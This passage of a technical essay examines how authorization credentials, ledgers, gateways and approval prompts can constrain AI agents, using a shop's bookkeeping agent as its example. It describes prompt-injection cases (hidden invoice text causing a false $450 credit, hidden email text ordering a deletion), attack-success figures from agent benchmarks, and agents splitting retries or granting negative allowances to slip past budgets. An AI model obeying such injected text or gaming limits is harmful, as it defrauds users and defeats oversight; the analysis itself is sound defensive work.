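Mittal and Thakkar call the later use of data the release problem. Cryptography can control who gets an invoice, but it cannot take back a readable copy once the agent has one.

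The accounting service could avoid releasing a copy of the invoices by making the agent read them in a closed environment, from which it could send out only corrections. Mittal and Thakkar suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This is the most promising technical answer to the owner's fourth term, because the service no longer has to infer why the agent opened an invoice.

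The environment has to let corrections out, though, and other data can leave with them. A correction usually has a comments field, where an agent could write a customer's address. The service could replace free text with a list of standard reasons. More data can leak through the language model. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent has to send invoice text to that company to get an answer. The owner would then need to have the model run inside the environment too, or have a contract with the model's provider.

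Auditing how an agent uses information is harder than auditing its access to that information. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends their planning account to information use by modelling what the planner knows. An auditor would compare the agent's behaviour after access with plans for the permitted purpose. But the accounting service's log ends when the invoice leaves the service, so any evidence of later use is with the company that runs the agent.

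### What data-protection law requires

The law can still restrict how data is used after it has left a service. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the GDPR applies to the shop, the owner is normally responsible for the personal data in her invoices. If the agent's operator starts using the invoices for its own purposes, the operator becomes responsible for that use.

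The legal test differs from her fourth term. Article 6(4) applies when a new use of data doesn't rest on consent or a specific law, and it lists factors for deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. These include the link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. Sending reminders to customers who pay late would probably be compatible because it is closely linked to billing, while selling their addresses probably would not be. But the owner told the agent to use the invoices only for reconciliation, so sending the reminders would break her term even if the law allowed it.

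Mittal and Thakkar conclude that a credential can enforce declared limits, but that the organisation responsible must still judge compatibility. Software could decide the obvious cases, but a resource server that receives a new purpose in a token has few of the facts that Article 6(4) requires. Someone has to find out how the organisation collected the data and what it told people at the time.

### How genomics handles permitted purposes

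Researchers who share human genetic data use a version of this arrangement. The Data Use Ontology, a standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), assigns codes to a dataset's permitted uses. `GRU` permits general research, `HMB` permits health, medical and biomedical research, and `DS` permits research on a named disease. Further codes add conditions, such as ethics approval or non-commercial use. The codes put the broad and tiered consents of biobank donors into a form that software can search.

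GA4GH Passports carry the resulting access decisions. A Passport is a collection of signed statements called visas, each in the same JSON Web Token format that many OAuth services use. Access usually works as follows:

1. The people in charge of a dataset read the donors' consent forms and assign the codes.
2. A researcher applies for access and describes the project.
3. A data access committee decides whether the project fits the codes. Software can compare a coded project with a coded dataset and suggest an answer.
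4. If the committee approves, an organisation acting for it issues a visa.
5. The service that holds the data checks the visa and lets the researcher in.

An invented visa, without some of its technical fields, could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://visas.example",
  "sub": "researcher-208",
  "iat": 1791795600,
  "exp": 1823331600,
  "ga4gh_visa_v1": {
    "type": "ControlledAccessGrants",
    "asserted": 1791795600,
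    "value": "https://biobank.example/datasets/710",
    "source": "https://biobank.example",
    "by": "dac"
  }
}
```

The visa identifies the researcher, the dataset and the organisation behind the decision, and `dac` shows that a data access committee made that decision. The `asserted` time is 12 October 2026, and the visa expires a year later. The visa contains neither the dataset's codes nor the researcher's project. The committee checks the purpose once, before step 4, and the data service checks only the result of that review.

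If the committee approved a diabetes study and the researcher uses the data to study ancestry instead, the visa stays valid and the downloads look the same as they would for the approved study. Repositories therefore also have researchers and their institutions sign agreements on use. Some require regular reports or let researchers analyse the data only on the repository's own computers. An institution that breaks its agreement can lose access to data that its other researchers need, so it has a reason to supervise its researchers.

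This works partly because there are few applications and the applicants are identifiable. A committee may take weeks to review a project that will run for years, but that would be far too slow for an agent's individual requests.

An accounting service could still borrow the method by reviewing an agent's operator before letting the agent connect, assigning standard codes such as "reconciliation only" and "no disclosure to other companies", and requiring the operator to accept them by contract. The owner would choose among agents with suitable codes, and the token could refer to the review. The service would need to repeat the review if the operator changed its business or its model provider, because the earlier decision would have been about a different use of the owner's invoices.

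## Can a credential take account of the circumstances of its use?

An accounting service can't see why an agent wants an invoice, but it can check whether an auditor's review is open and add up the corrections the agent has already posted. The shop owner's third and fifth terms depend on these two facts, which can change after the authorization server signs a token. Nobody can then update the token without invalidating its signature.

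"Context" can mean several things here, and a token handles some of them better than others.

| Kind of context | Example from the shop | What a token can state | What needs a live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts at the moment of use | Whether an auditor's review is open | The rule, and whether a review was open when the server issued the token | Whether a review is open now |
| History of earlier acts | The total of corrections so far | The $3,000 limit, and the total at issue | The current total |
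| Social setting | Customers gave the shop their details to buy things and receive bills | Who receives which kind of data | Whether this disclosure is one that customers would expect |

Time, in the first row, is easy to check because every resource server has a clock, so a token can carry an expiry date. A service can also read the network address of a request and apply a rule like "only from the office network" without querying another system. The state of an audit is harder to check, because it may be recorded only in the auditor's system.

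### Keeping the total under $3,000

Six corrections of $499 come to $2,994, which satisfies the owner's third term. A seventh brings the total to $3,493. Each correction is under $500, so a service that checks each request on its own accepts all seven.

The accounting service is the natural place to keep the running total, since every correction passes through its ledger. The total has to add up the sizes of corrections and ignore their signs, because otherwise a correction of $499 and one of minus $499 would cancel out, and the agent could keep posting without ever reaching the limit. The service also needs a rule for whether the $499 becomes available again if the owner reverses a correction, which her terms don't cover. The total should be kept for the grant rather than the token, because a total kept for the token would return to zero every hour.

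The count can still fail if two agents work at once. Suppose the service has posted five corrections, worth $2,495, and two agents each propose another $499 at the same moment. The service checks each proposal against the same starting total, gets $2,994 both times, and accepts both. The total is now $3,493. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves the general point with a budget of 10, from which two agents may each validly spend 6. Further checks between the agents don't help if none of them includes the combined total. To prevent the overspending, the paper proposes either a single ledger that checks the total when the spending takes effect or separate quotas that add up to the budget.

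Quotas need no communication between agents. If two agents have $1,500 each, each can post three $499 corrections, for a total of $2,994 again. But if one agent finds five such errors and the other finds none, the first has to stop after three, although $1,503 of the owner's limit remains. With four agents and $750 each, each agent can post only one $499 correction.

*Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, sets quotas by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from that of the delegating agent. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one, but the next version fixed this. Prakash's protocol doesn't subtract sub-agents' allowances from the budget, so ten sub-agents could each receive the full amount.

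A shared ledger wastes less of the limit, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that it has to check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step. The first of the two simultaneous requests would then raise the reserved total to $2,994, and the second would fail.

Lost replies cause another problem. Suppose the agent sends the sixth correction and the connection drops before the answer arrives. If the ledger releases the $499, the agent can use it again, even though the original correction may have gone through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the amount reserved until somebody establishes whether it did. Ordinary software often repeats the request with the same identifier, so that the service can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its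 plan. It might split the $499 into $250 and $249 and send two requests with new identifiers, which the service would treat as new work.

No single service can keep the count if a limit spans several of them. If the owner had set one limit for ledger corrections and bank refunds together, neither the accounting service nor the bank would have access to the other's amounts. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert gives them all the same reason to buy at once. Checks on individual purchases let the total reach $600,000, which is 2.4 times the daily limit, while a shared ledger blocks further orders before the total passes $250,000. Overruns also happen in practice, and *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* cites a collection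 of 63 from production systems.

The operator of a ledger shared by several companies learns about every transaction. If the ledger goes offline, each service must either stop the agent or risk letting it exceed the limit.

### Checking each request as it arrives

Runtime enforcement means checking each action when the agent attempts it, with current information. Engineers usually divide the work between an enforcement point, which intercepts the request and can block it, and a decision point, which applies the policy. Other systems supply the facts. A $499 correction could go through these steps:

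1. The agent sends the correction with its token to a gateway in front of the accounting service.
2. The gateway verifies the token and passes the amount and the grant's identifier to the decision point.
3. The decision point gets the current total from the ledger and the state of the audit from the auditor's system.
4. It checks that the correction is under $500, that the new total would be under $3,000, and that no review is open.
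5. If all three conditions hold, it reserves the $499 and the gateway forwards the correction. If any fails, the gateway refuses.

The token still identifies the grant and sets the outer limits, but the facts in step 3 come from elsewhere.

Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the enforcement point and find the same trade-off throughout. A check beside the language model has a lot of information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach the service by another route. A check inside the service is harder to avoid, but often has information only about who holds the credential. The paper recommends using several positions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general mail permission, so the mail service also accepts a message to Bob. An extra check at a gateway that still had the original rule could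 stop that message.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store most of the permission as links in a graph instead of in the token. Their framework adds rules for agents on top of a service's existing rules for people. An agent may read a document only if two conditions hold when it asks. A chain of delegations must lead to the agent from a person who may read the document, and the agent must have an active session in the area of work the document belongs to. Each link can also have its own conditions. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while it runs inside the company network. If she removes the link or the agent leaves the network, the agent's next request fails, whatever token it still holds.

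The proof shows that the added rules never change what a person can access, and that every permitted agent has an unbroken chain back to somebody with permission. But the proven conditions don't link a session to the particular delegation it is supposed to belong to. Suppose an agent works for the shop owner and a café owner and has sessions open for both. If the café owner told it to open the shop's ledger, the conditions would still hold, because the shop owner's delegation and the shop's session both exist.

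Ibrahim and Li tested the framework on synthetic versions of a document-sharing service and a workplace chat service, with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although the agent rules roughly doubled the mean time in the largest models. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. The underlying rule language has no general way to count, so the owner's $3,000 limit would still need a separate ledger. The framework also protects a service only if all its requests pass through an enforcement point.

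### Bounded Agents: remembering earlier acts

An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and permission to send email outside the company, and do harm only by combining them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that keeps a history of each session, out of the model's reach, and applies six checks to every proposed action:

- The acting agent has a verified place in the chain of delegation.
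- The action is within scope, stays within the session's budgets, and completes no forbidden combination with earlier actions.
- The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
- A high-impact action has a separate approval.
- The gateway can write a record of the action.
- The action fits the intent that the person or organisation declared at the start.

The list of forbidden combinations can include longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a new file and sending that file. Muruaga proves that no permitted series of actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof assumes that the list covers every such outcome and doesn't change during the session, that the gateway checks actions one at a time, and that attackers can't break into the gateway.

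Muruaga assumed that the model had already given in to manipulation, so that the test measured only the gateway. He inserted the attacker's action right after the first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. He also checked whether the rules would stop each of 1,054 prepared attacks from a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

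| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data, with one forbidden pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
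| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row matters most for the shop because it covers the kind of attack the shop suffered, a single permitted action with harmful details. Hidden text in an invoice led the bookkeeping agent to post a false $450 credit. The gateway doesn't examine such details, and Muruaga leaves checking them to other software.

The protection also blocks some legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on its users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when all the checks were on. The benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga himself designed the additional attacks on his system.

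The gateway could enforce the owner's third term only crudely. Its budgets can limit the number of irreversible acts, but not their total dollar value. If the accounting service classed corrections as irreversible, a limit of six would keep the total below $3,000, because each correction is under $500, but it would also stop the agent after six corrections of $5. A bigger problem is that the history restarts with each session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent read data in one session and sent it out in the next, and the gateway allowed it. A bookkeeping agent that starts a new session every night until 31 December would need a history that lasts as long as the grant.

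### AGENTCAP: a new token for each action

A gateway can also use current information when it issues a token, if the token lasts only seconds. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent requests a token for each tool call. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

The system issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The tool must be on an approved list, and the agent must declare a permitted purpose. The agent must also hold valid tokens for any preliminary steps, such as looking up the balance, and the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with those it already has. Sensitive values must come from a trusted source. The last two conditions depend on the agent's conduct. Its trust score must be high enough, and the system must not have isolated it. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with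 each refused or abnormal action. Three such actions reduce it to 0.274, and an agent with a score below 0.3 loses all its permissions.

The language model declares the purpose, so that check has the same weakness as any purpose label. The check on the source of values is more useful. The system refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in the free text of a document, but allows it if the user named the recipient. This could stop the false credit. But a bookkeeping agent takes nearly all its values from invoices, so whoever writes the policy has to trust some invoice fields, probably including the customer's account number. If the fraudster is already a customer of the shop, that trusted field contains the fraudster's account number, and the system would allow the credit.

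Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two OpenAI models on both benchmarks. The attacks had to mislead the models without outside help, so the figures aren't comparable with Muruaga's.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
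| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies before the tests and didn't change them afterwards, but they could see the benchmarks' tools and user tasks as they wrote. An accounting service doesn't know in advance what its customers will ask for, so it would probably refuse more legitimate requests. Even with that advantage, one of their policies contained a permission that no agent could obtain, because one rule required a token that another excluded. Their analysis software found the mistake.

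AGENTCAP as it stands doesn't cover the owner's audit term. The balance rule requires a token for the lookup, whatever the result. A similar rule for audits would establish that the agent could ask whether there was a review, but not that there was none. The call limit also doesn't add up dollar amounts.

### Asking the owner about an exception

The seventh correction may be justified, so the service should ask the owner. Two existing standards provide ways to do this.

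With OAuth's step-up authentication, the service rejects a token because the owner's last login was too long ago or too weak. It returns the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and can specify how recent or strong a new login must be. (MCP's similarly named step-up authorization requests more scopes.) Step-up authentication suits an owner who is at her browser. A new login confirms that she is there but doesn't by itself show that she accepts the correction.

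An agent that works overnight needs a way to reach her elsewhere. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, works like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies the owner and can include a short message.
2. The server gives the agent a request number and contacts the owner, typically through an app on her phone.
3. The owner approves or refuses.
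4. If she approves, the agent receives a token, either by checking back or because the server notifies it.

The request can include authorization details that specify the exact correction. Her phone might show: "The agent has posted six corrections totalling $2,994. Allow one more of $499, for a total of $3,493?" Surapani and colleagues would also show her which sources influenced the request and let her change the details instead of only accepting or refusing.

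Her approval should cover this correction only. If it raised the limit, the eighth correction might go through without her being asked. Muruaga's gateway uses a single-use approval that contains a hash of the action, its target and its details, so the agent can't use an approval for $499 to post $4,990. The gateway requires an approval when a weighted score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity passes a threshold. When Muruaga simulated a person's approval wherever it was the only thing missing, the loss of completed tasks fell from 13.9 points to 8.6. A real owner might be asleep, so the correction would have to wait until morning.

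### Does the information suit its setting?

The third kind of context is harder to check. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to send test results to a specialist, for instance, but not to their employer. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow in this theory, and according to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the setting. For a July invoice, they match token fields as follows:

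| Parameter | The July invoice | Nearest field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The accounting service | `aud` | The agent, if it passes the invoice on |
| Recipient | The bookkeeping agent | `client_id`, `azp` or `act` | The agent's operator, the model's provider and later recipients |
| Data subject | The customer | None | Everything |
| Information type | An invoice | `scope`, or `datatypes` in authorization details | What this particular invoice reveals |
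| Transmission principle | In confidence, to settle the accounts | No standard field, though `exp` sets a time limit | Confidentiality and the terms for passing data on |

The `sub` field identifies the shop owner, so it doesn't fill the third row. The customer whose details are on the invoice doesn't appear in the token.

A service could add the missing fields, and some drafts already have one for purpose, but somebody would still have to decide which combinations are acceptable. *Privacy Conductor* describes an early formal version of the theory that took its norms from legislation, and later studies that asked people what they considered appropriate. For agents, the norms may be hard to choose in advance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may turn one instruction into actions on several services and work in many settings at once.

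Information can also leak through details that look harmless. *PrivacyFlow* warns that an agent may leave out a sensitive fact but disclose enough for the recipient to work it out. If the bookkeeping agent adds the comment "send future bills to Ward 6", a reader can tell that the customer is in hospital, even if the sender, the recipient and the type of data all match the token.

### Separate credentials for work and private life

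South and colleagues propose to handle part of this problem by giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal matters. A service would reject actions that cross the boundary between them, such as using information from work documents to fill in a personal form.

Separate credentials would have the same advantages as separate grants or Missions, but they wouldn't be enough to enforce the boundary in the example. The same assistant holds both credentials and remembers what it reads, so it can enter text from a work document in a personal form an hour later. The service that receives the form gets a valid personal credential and the text, but no record of where the text came from. The assistant would also need separate memories for work and personal use. A better basis for the proposal would be IsolateGPT, a system described by Zhou and Zhang that keeps the contexts of different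 applications apart and controls what passes between them.

Two settings are also too few. The owner's doctor and her sister both belong to her private life, but she may not want her sister to read what she told the doctor. Some information also has to cross between settings. If the owner runs the shop in her own name, for example, she may have to report its profit on her personal tax return. Separate credentials make sense as a first division, as long as the assistant keeps a separate memory for each and the owner can allow particular transfers.

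### Who decides what the circumstances are?

The owner's rule about audits needs a live check, but she never defined when an audit begins. It could begin when the auditor announces it, when the auditor first opens the ledger, or when the accounting service receives a formal notice. Whoever writes the service's policy will choose one of these, and will also decide whether a reversed correction counts towards the $3,000, which invoice fields the system trusts, and how risky an action must be before she gets a call.

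These choices affect the outcome as much as her own terms do. Muruaga needed three to nine forbidden pairs for each area he tested, and leaving out one pair let 39.9% of the data-theft attacks through. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their software cannot make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source.

Leaving such choices to specialists is often sensible. The owner probably doesn't know how her auditor's system reports a review, and she wouldn't want the service to ask her. She has more reason to object if the policy gives the agent wider permission than she did. A service could tighten its policy without consulting her but ask for her approval before loosening it. Progent, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, requires such approval when a policy expands.

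The service would have to apply the rule to definitions too, because changing a definition can loosen a policy without changing any of its limits. If the accounting service stops counting reversed corrections in November, the agent can post more than it could in October, even though the owner's grant still shows the same $3,000 limit.

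## Does the credential match what the person agreed to?

A service can change what a limit means after the owner has approved it. But much of her meaning may be gone before then, because her intention takes several forms on its way to becoming a token, and she controls only some of them. Her fifth term, that the agent must stop posting while an auditor's review is open, might change like this:

| Step | The audit term | Who chooses the form |
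|---|---|---|
| What she wants | The figures stay still while the auditor examines them | The owner |
| What she says | "Don't post anything while the auditor's in" | The owner |
| What the software requests | Permission to post when `audit_open` is false | The agent |
| What the screen shows | "Post corrections under $500. Pauses during audits." | The authorization server |
| What she approves | She reads "under $500" and presses Allow | The owner |
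| What the token permits | `corrections.post` | The authorization server |

"The auditor's in" suggests a visit to the shop, but the auditor may work from home. The `audit_open` flag might not change until the accounting service receives a formal notice. "Pauses during audits" seems to cover tax inspections, which the flag doesn't track. Finally, the server supports only plain scopes, so it drops the condition. The agent can therefore post in the middle of a review, even though nobody lied and most of the changes look reasonable on their own.

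Software can catch the last loss by comparing the request with the token. It is harder to check whether the sentence on the screen means the same as the rule behind it. Only the owner can tell whether her words expressed what she wanted, and she may not find out until the agent posts on the wrong day. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish whether a policy expresses the delegation the user intended from whether the agent's actions comply with the policy.

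People also leave a lot out of their instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but no permitted operations, recipients or end date. The agent works out a series of operations from the goal, and so decides much of what it will ask permission for.

### What people notice on permission screens

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of their participants paid attention to the permissions Android listed when they installed an app. In their online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

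In a 2015 study by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, 36 people spent a week using phones that logged how apps used their permissions, then reviewed examples. They would have liked to block over a third of the requests, and at least 80% would have blocked at least one. They had installed these apps and accepted the permissions, but had not pictured how the apps would use them.

David Balash and colleagues (2022) studied third-party access to Google accounts, which uses OAuth. In their first survey, 52% of 432 people remembered authorizing at least one third-party app. Of the 214 who later checked their accounts, 67% had at least one. They worried more about apps seeing their email address than about broader access to calendars, messages and files, perhaps because they assumed that Google had vetted the apps.

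These studies are old, and the screens have improved since, but the shop owner faces a harder version of the same task. People can guess roughly what a torch app will do with a phone's camera, but she is giving permission to an agent that will decide how to use it after she has left the page.

### How often people approve agents' requests

Agents can also ask for permission far more often than apps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve many commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August 2026.

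A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan simply to try a different approach. Still, people do push back when they are asked about the whole job and have time to think.

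Anthropic also ran an experiment that separates harmless prompts from harmful ones. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| Result | Number of testers' sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and Anthropic's automatic check blocked the command | 137 |
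| Only the automatic check blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline supports the worry that repeated requests wear people down, as they did with the biobank donors.

The testers worked in an environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had reason to welcome the result. But even if the true catch rate were three times as high, most dangerous commands would still get through. People seldom make an informed decision by the fiftieth click, so an authorization server can't safely assume that every click is one.

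### When one approval becomes standing consent

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either run it in a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder reports that an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

"Don't ask again" turns approval of one act into standing consent for later ones, usually without showing the user a description of them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. The tool can also search the user's home directory, and the stored permission doesn't distinguish between the two. A standing permission for a file tool may likewise cover both listing and deleting files if the two actions share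 an identifier. The paper proposes a policy engine that detects when a request goes beyond the original setting and either asks again or refuses.

Similarly, if the shop owner clicks "always allow" when the agent corrects a $12 typing error, the record may show permission for every correction the agent ever posts.

### When software approves for the user

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. A classifier, which is itself a language model, now decides about actions that would otherwise have needed the user. Anthropic describes how it works:

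1. Actions on a list of safe tools, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could talk it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hidden instructions.
3. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked.
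4. If the action stays blocked, the agent looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

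In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

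The commands in the testers' experiment were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. The false $450 credit would look like ordinary bookkeeping. Automatic checks therefore seem a good replacement for tired people approving risky commands, but a weaker one for the owner's judgement about which correction is right.

Approval by a classifier should not be recorded as the user's own. The record should show who or what made the decision, as it should when an employer approves access for its staff.

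### Choosing permissions from the task

The owner would have less to approve if software could work out the narrowest permissions for her task. South and colleagues proposed translating instructions into access rules but did not test the accuracy of the translation. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tested a related step in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*. In their design, a trusted intermediary passes the user's original words to the authorization server, which compares them with the tools the agent requests.

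The ASTRA dataset was built from 12 public MCP servers. For sets of one, two or three tools, a language model wrote tasks that needed those tools but didn't name them. The test mixed correct requests with wrong ones. Four-fifths of the wrong requests were for tools on the same server as the right tool, and the rest were for tools on an unrelated server.

One method generated a description of an ideal tool and looked for the closest real one. For tasks that needed one tool, it approved only 55% of the valid requests. The other method asked GPT-4o whether each requested tool suited the task, and did better:

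| Tools needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | About 7% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | About 10% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | About 13% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if the test contained equal numbers of right and wrong requests, which fits the published scores. Both kinds of error increase as the task grows, but missing permissions increase much faster.

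Errors also add up within a task, because an agent that lacks one of three tools may not be able to finish. If the refusals were independent, all three tools would be approved in 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19%, of tasks, and about 81% would be missing at least one. El Helou and colleagues found a similar rate of missing permission, 0.78, for tasks with three tools.

On a second dataset, Toucan, the same method approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. Toucan's tasks often read like a list of actions, one for each tool. The owner could get a similar improvement by listing every action herself, but then she would be doing most of the work the matching was supposed to save her.

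A newer system, *CAPMAS* (2026), trains a small model on descriptions of all the available tools. Using ASTRA and another dataset, it found every needed permission for about 91% of requests while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. A task that needs three tools could still receive seven it doesn't need. The system also needs descriptions of every tool in advance, so it suits a company's own systems better than an agent that encounters new services.

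*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a job needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making the rules stricter or more lenient can't fix both errors, because stricter rules would reduce the excess permissions but make the omissions worse.

### Choosing permissions from the agent's plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works from the agent's plan instead of interpreting the user's words. The plan lists the calls the agent intends to make, and a service's documentation lists the scopes that allow each call, so the narrowest scopes can be calculated.

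It isn't always obvious which scopes are narrowest, because a call often works under several. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. Suppose the bookkeeping agent needs to list invoices and list payments, and the accounting service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Calls it allows | Lists invoices? | Lists payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoices.read` | 4 | Yes | No |
| `payments.read` | 5 | No | Yes |
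| `matching.read` | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Choosing the smallest scope for each call gives the first two scopes, which allow nine calls between them if they don't overlap. Choosing `matching.read` allows only six. MiniScope finds such answers by solving an integer program:

```
minimise    cost(1)·x(1) + cost(2)·x(2) + ...
such that   for every planned call, at least one chosen scope covers it
            each x is 1 (chosen) or 0 (not chosen)
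```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of calls it allows. This is a rough measure of risk, because it rates a scope that allows one call to delete the ledger as less risky than one that allows four ways to read it. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute other weights. Two different sets of scopes can also tie, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. If the choice is between seeing customers' addresses and seeing their payment history, neither is clearly the least access, and the owner may have a preference.

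Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. As a baseline, they gave language models the same plan and the same list of scopes, and asked for the least permission. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and the open-weight ones 20–34%. When the models chose too much, or more than MiniScope did, the excess grew once a job involved several applications:

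| Model | One call, one application | Several calls, one application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

A value of 1.12 means that the model's choice allowed 12% more calls than MiniScope's. The proprietary models rarely left out a needed permission, except in Outlook's mail and calendar. There, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`, despite its name. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

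This comparison uses MiniScope's own answer as the standard, so no other method can beat it. But even MiniScope's minimum allowed about 30 calls on average, because a scope is often so broad that the best choice still covers far more than the job.

The same calculation showed that some products requested more access than their descriptions implied. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 calls, but its listed features needed only 32. The extra calls could change and delete mail, although the interface offered only reading. Six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025 requested more than they needed, so users who relied on the product descriptions would have approved more than they thought.

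The weakness of starting from a plan is that the agent writes it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an email contains hidden text telling the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan needs permission to delete. The user then has to notice that the new request is odd. Zhu and colleagues assume that users decide correctly, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. If the agent already has permission to delete, the user isn't asked. The paper reports no test with real people, only with simulated users, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests over three months of Gmail use.

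*Beyond OAuth* (2026) treats the user's submitted task as the authorization. Its system, PAuth, checks the values in a call as well as the kind of call, so "pay Till Supplies $189" would not permit a payment of $900. PAuth reportedly allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack in its tests. But a benchmark has to define in advance which calls the user wanted, and a request like "Sort out the third quarter" doesn't specify them.

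### What a record of consent proves

If some mismatch is unavoidable, a record of what happened lets people find it. Data-protection specialists developed consent receipts for this purpose, and the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, published a specification for them in 2018. The person gets a receipt recording who collected which data, for what purposes, when, and under which privacy policy. In 2023 the international standards bodies published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 27560, that separates the organisation's own record from the receipt it hands out.

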